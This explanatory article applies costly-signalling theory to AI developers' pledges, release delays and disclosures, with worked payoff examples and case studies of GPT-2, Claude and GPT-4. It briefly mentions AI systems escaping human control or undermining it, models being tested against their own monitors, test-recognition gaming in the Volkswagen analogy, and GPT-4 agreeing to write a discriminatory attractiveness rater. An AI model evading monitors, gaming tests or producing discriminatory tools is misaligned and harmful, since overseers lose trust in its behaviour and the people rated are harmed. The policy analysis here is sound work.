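# Costly signals in AI governance: how developers' pledges and release choices can reveal their intentions

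## The problem of reading an AI developer's intentions

In AI governance, a costly signal is an observable action or promise from which outsiders can infer something about an AI developer's intentions, because a developer with different intentions would lose too much by copying it. Economists and international relations scholars developed the idea for settings such as job markets and military crises. Since about 2023, policy researchers have applied it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say they take seriously the chance that their systems could escape human control or help someone build a weapon or break into critical networks. Some have also withheld models, turned down contracts or slowed their training. How much outsiders should infer from such decisions depends on what the developer gave up and on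 which other developers would have been willing to give up as much.

### What a developer knows and outsiders do not

A developer knows how its newest model did in testing, which worries its safety staff raised, and what its managers would do if a competitor were about to release first. Outsiders mostly see the product and the press release, and they cannot repeat the work to find out more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than those they offer the public.

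*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know about the models that developers use for their own research. The list includes how long the models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to get a model past its own monitors. Honest answers could reveal trade secrets to competitors or draw regulators' attention. Silence is therefore hard to interpret, because a careful company protecting its secrets may publish as little as a careless one with something to hide.

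Voluntary disclosure fills only part of the gap. Many developers have published a safety framework, which sets rules for testing their models and for what they will do if the models prove dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve frameworks, three of which commit the developer to ongoing public disclosure of its risk assessments.

Even a developer that publishes a lot chooses how to word what it publishes. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI had markedly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in a private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall factor above two plausible. The public wording therefore matched the central estimate but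 left out the uncertainty around it. Outsiders learned of this uncertainty because Anthropic had shown the private version to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, while keeping the right to redact non-public information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

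Full access would not settle everything either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Outsiders who cannot check whether a system is safe tend to ask instead whether the people in charge would stop if the tests went badly. A good answer to that question about intentions is worth less than it may seem, since a sincere developer can still misjudge its own system.

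### Cheap talk, types and costly signals

Game theorists call a sender's hidden disposition its type. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the word for a state's unobserved characteristics. For an AI developer, the relevant characteristic is how much speed or revenue it would give up to reduce a danger. A simple model has only two types of developer. The careful type would give up a lot, while the opportunistic type wants a reputation for care without the sacrifice. Real companies fall between the two and employ people of both sorts, but the simple model is enough to show why words alone don't reveal a developer's type.

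A statement is cheap talk if a developer loses nothing by making it or going back on it. "Safety is our highest priority" is an example. An opportunistic developer has every reason to say it, and a careful developer who says it sincerely gains nothing, because listeners know an opportunist would say the same. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2021) traces many strategic failures, including war, to people's inability to convey private information credibly when others know they have a motive to distort it.

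Job application letters are an everyday example of a signal that stopped working. A well-tailored letter used to take hours, and longer for someone who wrote poorly or knew little about the job. Employers could therefore learn something about an applicant from a good letter, even if the job involved no writing. Language models now let weak applicants produce a good letter as easily as strong ones, so the letters have lost their use to employers, though they may read better than before. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* describes research which finds that, as a result, wages in the market drop by 5%, employers fill slightly fewer jobs, and the new equilibrium favours low-ability applicants over high-ability ones.

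The same reasoning applies to a developer that spends money on safety. If careful and careless companies would both find the expense worthwhile, then paying it doesn't show which kind of company the developer is.

A company loses nothing on the day it makes a public promise, but the promise can still carry information if breaking it later would harm the company. That harm is usually an audience cost, the loss of reputation, staff, customers or votes that follows a broken public promise. Audience costs arise only if an audience notices the breach and minds it. Patell and Guest doubt, for instance, that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

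Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, concluded that AI companies' explicit commitments to behave ethically cannot, on their own, serve as signals of ethical intent, because a signal would have to reliably accompany ethical conduct. Rosenstock also saw a trade-off. A developer can send a low-cost signal without changing what it does, but a signal costly enough to deter opportunists might also leave careful companies unable to compete.

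### Who would act on a credible signal

If rivals could tell that a developer intended to be careful, they could be more careful themselves with less fear of falling behind. This argument goes back to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three were at OpenAI. The paper describes a race in which coming first is worth more than coming second. If one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut their testing too. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives the hypothetical example of a company that releases an image-recognition model its engineers have not adequately evaluated, for fear that a competitor will get to market first. "Cooperation" here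 means that companies maintain an acceptable level of precaution while still competing in everything else.

Whether precaution pays depends on what a company expects of its rival. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival being careful. Write *a* for its payoff when both are careful, *b* when it is careful and the rival rushes, *c* when it rushes past a careful rival, and *d* when both rush. Being careful is then the better choice if

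*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Askell and colleagues leave the payoffs as letters. Some invented numbers show how the inequality behaves:

| Payoff to the company | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 8 | 4 |

If a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will be careful, it expects a payoff of 5 from taking precautions and 6 from rushing, so it rushes. At 75%, the expected payoffs are 7.5 and 7, so it takes the precautions. Its best choice switches when the probability passes two-thirds. Only the company's belief about its rival differs between the two cases, while the technology, the market and its own values stay the same. A credible signal from the rival can change that belief.

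The result depends on the payoffs, though. If rushing past a careful rival were worth 12 instead of 8, rushing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and even complete trust would not persuade a company to be careful. Something else would have to change first, such as the company's liability for accidents or the rules it works under. Askell and colleagues expect close competition to strengthen the incentive to rush, because a small lead is then worth more. They also allow that trust can backfire. If a company does best by doing the opposite of its rival, evidence that the rival is careful is a reason to rush. Their whole analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, which they concede may not exist.

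A developer that announces it is withholding a model because it is dangerous also reveals that it has such a model. The announcement can reassure rivals about the developer's motives but alarm them about its progress. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a game-theoretic paper by researchers at UCLA, finds that competitors may compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but may cut corners to win if they discover that they are close.

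Regulators would use a credible signal of a developer's intentions to decide how strict to be. Askell and colleagues warn that a regulator who cannot assess how risky a system is may be too severe or too lenient. A regulator who could tell careful developers from opportunistic ones would know where to send inspectors. Once a legislature gives regulators the power to compel disclosure, they depend less on voluntary signals than competitors and customers, who have no such power.

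The stakes are higher for foreign governments. Patell and Guest consider a state that comes to believe the United States will use powerful AI to threaten its survival, and so weighs a preventive attack. Convincing evidence of American restraint would make such an attack less likely. Their proposals mostly concern the US government, but foreign observers do not always separate companies from states. They note that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, as an indication of American state power. A company's conduct may therefore influence how a foreign government interprets US intentions, whether or not the company means it to.

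Employees and recruits can respond most directly, by joining, staying, leaving or raising an alarm. Employees see more than the public does, but a member of a safety team may still not know what the board would decide under pressure. Charnock and colleagues list assurance for such staff as one benefit of fuller disclosure. To make more use of what insiders know, Brundage proposes in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* a global scheme that pays whistleblowers who expose false claims, modelled on the bounties the US securities regulator offers for reports of fraud.

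Customers who could recognise a careful developer might pay more for its products or refuse to buy from others. This would only partly reward care, because many of the people an AI system might harm never bought it. Members of the public who are not customers can act politically instead, mainly by voting and pressing for regulation.

### From *Decoding Intentions* to four questions

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought the idea of costly signals to policy readers in *Decoding Intentions*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They define these signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down or fails to do as it said. They wanted to help policymakers reveal their own intentions and judge other people's, so that a misreading would not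 escalate into a crisis. Two of the brief's three case studies concern governments (military AI, and AI that respects democratic values), and the third concerns companies' decisions about releasing language models. That December, Daniels took the argument to a wider audience in *Costly signaling*, an op-ed for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

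The definition of a costly signal suits promises best. A company that shelves a finished product loses the sales whether or not it later keeps its word, and the brief accounts for such cases by sorting signals into four kinds according to when and how the sender incurs the cost. The definition comes from diplomacy, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments and that not every signal is intentional.

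Applied to a particular pledge, refusal or delay, the theory comes down to four questions.

1. What did it cost? The bill includes lost revenue, lost time and any penalty for going back on a promise, minus whatever the developer gained. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Keeping that promise could cost a fortune; making it cost very little.

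2. Would an insincere developer have paid the same? A company whose model is not ready gives up little by delaying it, and a company with no prospect of winning a contract gives up nothing by refusing it.

3. Could outsiders check it? Brundage recalls the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker had rigged its diesel engines to run cleaner during official tests than on the road. A laboratory result told regulators little once the manufacturer could recognise the test.

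4. Who changed their behaviour because of it? A competitor might add a month of testing, a regulator might ease or tighten a rule, and an engineer might turn down a better-paid job elsewhere. Receivers can also ignore an expensive and sincere signal, or act on a statement that cost its sender nothing.

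## What makes a signal credible

The economist Michael Spence gave costly signalling its standard form in 1973, in a model of the job market. Employers in the model can see an applicant's education but not their ability. Able people find studying easier. If employers pay the right premium for a degree, able people will get one and less able people will decide it isn't worth the effort, so the degree identifies the able. Quek notes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Spence assumed education did nothing for productivity, so it was valuable to an employer only for what it revealed about the applicant.

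### Why the cost must differ between types

An AI developer that delays a release is in a similar position to Spence's student. Suppose outsiders' trust is worth 10 to a developer, in units of profit. Delaying costs a careful developer 6, because it would have spent part of the time on extra testing anyway. It costs an opportunist 14, because the opportunist would have started selling at once. The careful developer therefore gains 4 by delaying, while the opportunist would lose 4 and so doesn't delay. In this separating outcome, only the careful type delays, so anyone who sees a delay can infer that the developer is careful.

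Making the delay more costly doesn't help if it becomes more costly for everyone. If it cost both types 9, both would delay, and if it cost both 11, neither would. Outsiders learn nothing in either case because the two types act alike, which is called a pooling outcome.

A signal can fail to separate careful developers from opportunists even when it costs them different amounts. If trust is worth 20, perhaps because a large government contract depends on it, and the costs stay at 6 and 14, the careful developer gains 14 by delaying and the opportunist gains 6. Both delay, so outsiders can't tell them apart. Outsiders may therefore learn less from a delay announced while a big contract is at stake than from the same delay when less is at stake. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) describes a related outcome among people who submit work to show their ability. The more able do the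 work by hand and the less able use AI. Their costs differ, but the quality is the same, so the work doesn't show which people are more able.

The outcome depends on how outsiders treat a signal that everyone sends. Suppose careful developers and opportunists are equally common. A customer who signs with any developer at least 50% likely to be careful will keep rewarding both. A warier customer might scale the reward to its confidence, paying 20 if it is certain the developer is careful and 10 at even odds. If everyone delays, a delay earns only 10, which is less than it costs an opportunist, so some opportunists stop delaying. A delay then becomes better evidence of care and earns more. The process settles when three in seven opportunists still delay. At that point, seven in ten delays come from careful developers and a delay earns 14, which equals its cost to an opportunist, so no opportunist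 gains by switching. Game theorists call this partial pooling, in which the signal is informative even though some opportunists send it.

### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists took up the idea to explain threats between states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to make a threat believable. The leader can sink costs, for instance by spending money upfront to mobilise troops, or tie hands by making the threat in public, so that voters will punish a retreat. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how the United States could credibly threaten war to defend its interests around the world. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, despite the greater risk of war, and never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon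 added that real leaders sometimes seem to bluff, and called this a puzzle.

Tying hands has an advantage for honest senders. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but not necessarily to an honest one. An honest sender who keeps a promise avoids the penalty for breaking it, while a sunk cost falls on honest and dishonest senders alike.

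Quek noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the final cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these distinctions produces four kinds of cost. The table gives AI examples of each from CSET's *Decoding Intentions*.

| | Same bill whatever the sender does later | Bill depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays now** | Sunk cost: building large facilities for testing AI models | Reducible cost: investing in models whose workings people can interpret |
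| **Sender pays later** | Installment cost: continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres | Tying hands: a public commitment to test and evaluate models |

Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. Quek gives the example of a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. It pays for them at once, but recovers part of the expense if it carries out its threat to fight, because it then loses fewer people. Interpretable models could work in a similar way for an AI developer. The research is expensive, but the developer can recover more of the money if it inspects its models and catches faults before customers do.

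An installment cost is only as reliable as whatever keeps the sender paying it. The sender can't avoid some future costs, such as the upkeep of a military base that would cost more to dismantle than to keep, but can cancel others. For example, a developer that announces yearly outside audits can drop them in the second year unless a contract or public anger stops it. Quek observes that cancellable installments may need a separate tied-hands signal to support them.

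Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade that the United States would have to maintain for months, an installment cost. He also evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, which would reduce the losses if war came. Withholding an AI model can combine costs too. The developer permanently gives up some sales and may also tie its hands by promising conditions for a later release.

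None of the four kinds of cost is informative if the developer would have incurred it anyway. Patell and Guest give the example of research on getting models to follow their written specifications, which developers want for their own reasons.

### Pledges and penalties

Suppose a developer can promise not to release a model before finishing a set of safety tests. Outsiders who take the promise at face value reward it with trust worth 10. Skipping the tests would gain a careful developer 4, a small amount because it minds the danger, and would gain an opportunist 12. A developer that never signed the pledge can skip the tests freely. One that signs and then skips them pays a penalty in fines, lost customers or departing staff. Each developer picks the largest number in its row:

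| Developer and penalty | Doesn't sign | Signs and keeps its word | Signs and breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, penalty 8 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Opportunist, penalty 8 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Careful, penalty 11 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Opportunist, penalty 11 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Careful under fierce competition, penalty 11 | 12 | 10 | 11 |

With a penalty of 8, the opportunist does best by signing the pledge and breaking it. That earns 10 + 12 − 8 = 14, against 12 for not signing. The careful developer signs too, so outsiders can't tell the two apart until the opportunist skips the tests. With a penalty of 11, signing and breaking the pledge would earn the opportunist only 11, so it doesn't sign. The careful developer still signs and keeps the pledge, so outsiders can tell the two apart on the first day by whether they sign.

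The penalty has to exceed 10, the value of the trust, because the opportunist gains only trust by signing. It gets the 12 from skipping the tests whether or not it signs.

Outsiders also have to notice the breach. If they catch four breaches in five, the expected penalty falls from 11 to 8.8, and the opportunist goes back to signing the pledge and breaking it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that agree to pace their work but can see each other's internal progress only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive.

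The last row of the table describes a careful developer whose circumstances have changed. A competitor is about to take its biggest customers, so skipping the tests would now gain it 12 instead of 4. Every number in its row now matches the opportunist's. If it hasn't signed yet, it will refuse to. If it has already signed, it will break its pledge, because the 12 it gains is more than the 11 it loses. This developer signed in good faith and would have kept its pledge if the gain had stayed at 4, so an outsider would be wrong to conclude from the broken pledge that it never meant to keep it.

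A careful developer that anticipates this may hedge its pledge. Yoder cites Fearon's argument that a sender who promises only a little must be weak, because an honest sender loses nothing by promising a lot. That reasoning suits a leader who knows what he will do next week, but a developer that can't predict the competition it will face in two years has an honest reason to write exceptions into its pledge. An opportunist looking for a way out would also want exceptions, and outsiders may be unable to tell which of the two wrote them.

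A pledge can also get the tests done without revealing which type of developer signed it. Suppose trust is worth 15 and the penalty is 13. The opportunist now earns 15 by signing and keeping its word, 14 by signing and breaking it, and 12 by not signing, so both types sign and finish the tests. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment and signalling, which scholars had often confused. Here the pledge commits both developers but signals nothing about either. This pledge is enough for someone who only wants the tests done, but it doesn't help anyone predict how a developer will behave where no pledge applies.

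### Reassuring a rival

Most of Fearon's examples involve leaders who want to look willing to fight, but a developer that slows down usually wants to persuade others that it isn't a threat. In the model in Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), costly signals can do this only if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd used the model to interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, treats trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

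Suppose a developer slows down first, hoping its rival will follow. It loses 6 if the rival races ahead. If the rival follows, a careful developer gains 10, while an opportunist, which worries less about the danger, gains 4. The careful developer will slow down first if it thinks the rival is more than 37.5% likely to follow, but the opportunist will do so only if it thinks the likelihood is above 60%. Between those figures, only a careful developer goes first, so going first is a good signal that a developer is careful.

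But the opportunist may instead plan to lull the rival into slowing down and then race past it. If that is worth 14, the opportunist will go first whenever it thinks the rival is more than 30% likely to follow. Kydd's condition then fails, because opportunists have more reason to make the gesture than careful developers do. A signal's credibility depends as much on what the sender gains from being trusted as on what it gives up to send the signal.

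Optimists in this literature hold that well-meaning states can always find a gesture large enough to be credible but small enough to risk. Yoder and Haynes (2020) examined this claim by testing Kydd's model in the laboratory. In a later, less hopeful article, Yoder argued that reassurance is systematically harder than signalling resolve, partly because the available gestures also harm honest senders. A state that cuts its forces to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against every other neighbour too. Likewise, a developer that pauses to reassure one competitor loses ground to all of them. If honest senders can risk only small gestures, dishonest ones can easily copy them.

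Safety warnings, like news of a withheld model, can alarm rivals about the sender's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to publish verifiable evidence of a danger so that defenders can fix it. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most if a competitor speeds up in response, so they withhold warnings more often. A laboratory can therefore keep quiet about a danger even though it wants defenders to act.

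In Ding's model, paying laboratories to report gets more of them to publish warnings, including some with leads to protect. But over a wide range of cases, it also makes each warning more likely to set off a chase, so counting warnings alone would make the subsidy look more successful than it is.

### When the prize is very large

The preventive attack that Patell and Guest want to avert is an extreme case for the theory. In their model, AI gives the leading state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way everywhere, indefinitely. They doubt that this will necessarily be possible, but a rival may go to war out of fear that it is.

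Sunk costs can't distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. Patell and Guest prove this formally, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose war would cost the leading state 10, and dominating its rival is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. To avert the war, a restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to 10. An aggressive state would accept up to 110, because peace also gives it time to dominate its rival. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since an aggressive state can bear them while it waits and then dominate its rival anyway.

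Tying hands faces what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, which is that a signal sent today has to hold in a future where the sender is far more powerful. A penalty that looks severe now may look trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer, and foreign governments may no longer be able to impose it. Yoder similarly argues that rising states in general have to behave well while they are weak, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they will do once they are strong.

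The type shift problem is that intentions change. Elections and appointments replace the people who made a promise, and power can change those who stay. In Patell and Guest's model the rival tolerates this risk only up to a point. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, *c* the cost of war to the rival, and *V* what the rival would lose if the other state dominated it. The rival refrains from attacking only if

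*p* ≤ *c* / *V*.

If a state would lose 10 from war and 100 from being dominated by a rival, it will accept at most a 10% chance that the rival will later decide to dominate it. If the chance is higher, the state may attack even if it fully believes the rival's present leaders.

Patell and Guest rate reducible costs among the more promising options. Their main example is escrow, in which the leading state hands valuable assets to a third party and gets them back only if it keeps its commitment. This gives the state a material reason to comply without relying on voters or foreign governments to punish it. However, the incentive ends when the third party returns the assets. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips, which the United States could keep indefinitely in a jurisdiction it doesn't control while using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States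 broke its commitment.

Escrow has other weaknesses. A deposit small enough for politicians to accept may be too small to matter later, and a dominant state might take it back by force. In the formal model, a deposit larger than the prize restrains both types of sender, so, like the penalty of 13 in the pledge example, it doesn't reveal which type the sender is. Patell and Guest find a separating outcome only under the odd assumption that an aggressive state would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

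Companies are weaker than the state in this model, which makes some signals easier for them to send. A court can fine a company, and a bank can hold a deposit that the company can't take back by force. The prize is also smaller, because an ordinary product release is worth a finite amount that a penalty can exceed. The power shift problem returns if a developer expects its future systems to make it so rich or influential that no fine would matter. Several American developers say they are trying to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, so some of them may expect this.

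The argument against sunk costs applies to AI developers wherever an opportunist has more to gain from being trusted than a careful company does. Lighter regulation, for example, is worth more to a company that plans to use the extra freedom. The type shift problem also applies almost unchanged, because boards replace chief executives, investors gain or lose control, and founders change their minds.

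Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases. A rival may doubt that AI can deliver such an advantage, or that the leading state would abuse it. The signal then only has to lower the rival's fear below the point at which it would attack. The same applies to a competing company deciding whether to take precautions.

### Noisy signals and changing meanings

A careful developer may skip a delay because its tests finished early, and an opportunist may delay because its product is full of bugs. Suppose careful developers delay 90% of the time and opportunists 30%, and an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be either. Out of 200 developers, 100 of each type, 90 careful ones and 30 opportunists would delay. Three-quarters of the delays come from careful developers, so seeing a delay should raise the outsider's belief that the developer is careful from 50% to 75%. In the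 previous section's example of two competing companies, a company took precautions once it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would do the same. A rival that started at 50% and expected a careful developer to take precautions would therefore take them too after seeing the delay.

The same delay does less to persuade a sceptic. Someone who starts with a 10% belief that the developer is careful should move only to 25%. If the developer doesn't delay, a 50% belief should fall to 12.5%. The size of the cost isn't an input to this calculation and matters only because it affects how often each type of developer delays.

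Those frequencies depend on how easy the signal is to fake. Rosenstock gives two examples from biology. A gazelle that sees a predator jumps high into the air, which a slow gazelle can't do. A poisonous frog has bright colours, but harmless frogs have evolved them too. Rosenstock treats cost and fakeability as two views of the same thing, since a signal is hard to fake when faking it would cost too much. An AI developer's published principles are closer to the frog's colours, while letting outsiders run their own tests is closer to the gazelle's jump, provided the developer can't prepare a special model for them.

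A signal's meaning also depends on context. Outsiders may not know, for example, whether a delayed model was ready to sell. Competition can also make solid evidence look suspicious. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, each of two laboratories has private evidence about risk and can show it to the other. A laboratory may not act on a true warning if it suspects its rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

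Signals also lose their meaning over time, often because people start to reward them. Rosenstock connects this with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Her example is a bounty that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, gives an example from online freelance platforms, which didn't charge workers to mark themselves as available. At first the mark helped employers find workers who had time. Eventually 88.6% of workers said they were available for 30 hours a week or more, however busy they were.

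The same could happen to release delays. If regulators began to favour companies that delay, and opportunists responded by delaying 80% of the time instead of 30%, a delay would raise an outsider's belief from 50% to only about 53%. An outsider who still relied on the old figures would trust too many developers.

Rosenstock's remedy is to use several kinds of evidence, so that an opportunist has more to imitate. If a second signal is as informative as the original delay and independent of it, seeing both raises belief from 50% to 90%. But independence is hard to establish. A company that postpones a release and also publishes a long safety report may have done both because the product wasn't ready and its engineers had time to write.

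## Withheld models before 2024: GPT-2, Claude and GPT-4

AI developers withheld models on safety grounds years before policy researchers began discussing this as costly signalling. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

### GPT-2, released in stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue a prompt of a sentence or two in the style of a news report. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full one. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quotes OpenAI's stated reason, "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". According to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), one fear was that people would use the model to fabricate news stories.

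OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model nine months after announcing it, following three smaller versions. The number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training, roughly measures a model's size.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI said in *GPT-2* (2019), a follow-up post that accompanied the August version, that it had been studying possible misuse with outside partners between releases. It also published a standard legal agreement to make such partnerships easier. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the August version changed its mind.

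By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI also reported that the software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted staged releases of their own. These staged releases are the best evidence that the delay influenced anyone else's behaviour, though the account comes from OpenAI.

Other developers had released larger language models by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists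 could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which it thought too low to rely on alone. It hoped releasing the model would help others build better detectors.

The lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked. People may have used the nine months to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous.

Some critics suspected the second and accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) is mocking, like much of the coverage. The evidence for the accusation is circumstantial. OpenAI got far more attention than a research paper usually brings, and it set up a for-profit arm the following month, when attention from investors was valuable. But it continued the partnerships and staged releases long after the first headlines.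 By April 2026, restricted releases were common enough for *TIME* to call "too dangerous to release" the new normal, in an article listed in CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026).

OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to sell in February 2019, so withholding GPT-2 cost it almost no revenue. The decision did annoy researchers who expected OpenAI to share its work because of its name. A developer that only wanted headlines might have accepted their annoyance, so the delay is weak evidence of which type of developer OpenAI was.

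### Claude, held back in 2022

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had more to lose by withholding a model. In spring 2022 it trained the first version of Claude, a chatbot, and used it for safety research without offering it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic began giving test users access to Claude within weeks and released it as a product in March 2023. In a strategy document that month, Anthropic explained that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

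In the CSET brief, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner called the delay a costly signal of restraint and used it as an example of a company doing more than making statements. They argued that by waiting until a competitor had released something similar, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the hasty corner-cutting that ChatGPT then seemed to cause. In their view, Anthropic had accepted a loss of revenue to promote better norms in the industry, and was not trying to recover it later through a larger market share.

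The brief classifies the lost revenue as an installment cost. That category fits awkwardly, because Anthropic could end the losses whenever it liked by releasing Claude, and did so soon after ChatGPT appeared. The lost revenue is closer to a sunk cost that grew each month.

### ChatGPT and the GPT-4 system card

The brief contrasts this with OpenAI's launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI published a system card with the model, a document that describes the dangers a developer found in a model and what it did about them. The company said it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because it worried about setting off a race. It had also asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect competitors. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce how much the launch sped competitors up. OpenAI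 launched without the extra wait and published the forecast in the system card.

OpenAI's card also documents numerous failures that the company had not fixed, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*. In one example, GPT-4 agrees to write a program that rates people's attractiveness by gender and race. Publishing such examples gives a company's critics material, and the eight months of work were expensive too.

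Researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks liked the system card, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged it less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly quiet "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's customers were already using, and this is presumably why the company saw no need for similar testing and disclosure. But ChatGPT's popularity alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid this sort of race. Critics also objected to ChatGPT's use of copyrighted material, the working conditions of the people who labelled its data, and how easily users got around its safety controls.

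The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, since few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. It is fairer as a point about receivers, who judge a company on everything it does and may give most weight to something it never intended as a signal. The system card also provided different information from the Claude delay. Readers could learn from the card what OpenAI had found and how candid it was prepared to be, but not whether it would give up a launch date, which it had not done in this case.

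### What the Claude delay cost, and who could see it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 podcast interview that the delay had a clear business cost, which Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports as losing the lead in consumer AI. He was judging with hindsight. In mid-2022 nobody knew that a chatbot would become one of the fastest-growing products in history, and OpenAI expected ChatGPT's launch to be a modest preview. Anthropic may have expected to give up little, even if it ended up giving up an enormous amount. Judging its intentions depends on what it expected at the time, and no public record shows that.

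An opportunist might also have waited. A young company with few engineers and no experience of consumer products has ordinary reasons not to launch one, and Claude was already useful for research. But an early release would probably have brought Anthropic publicity and investment, which it needed. Anthropic also said nothing in public about its restraint until 2023. This is slight evidence that it was sincere, because an opportunist trying to build a reputation would want people to notice. Still, Anthropic could have told potential employees and investors in private.

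The same silence made the delay almost useless as a signal at the time, because customers, regulators and most researchers could not respond to a decision they had never heard of. Even after March 2023, the signal went largely unnoticed, according to the CSET brief, because Anthropic had put the explanation in the middle of a long document. NDTV quotes Amodei as saying that the decision is "well documented", but readers who found the explanation had to take Anthropic's word for its motive.

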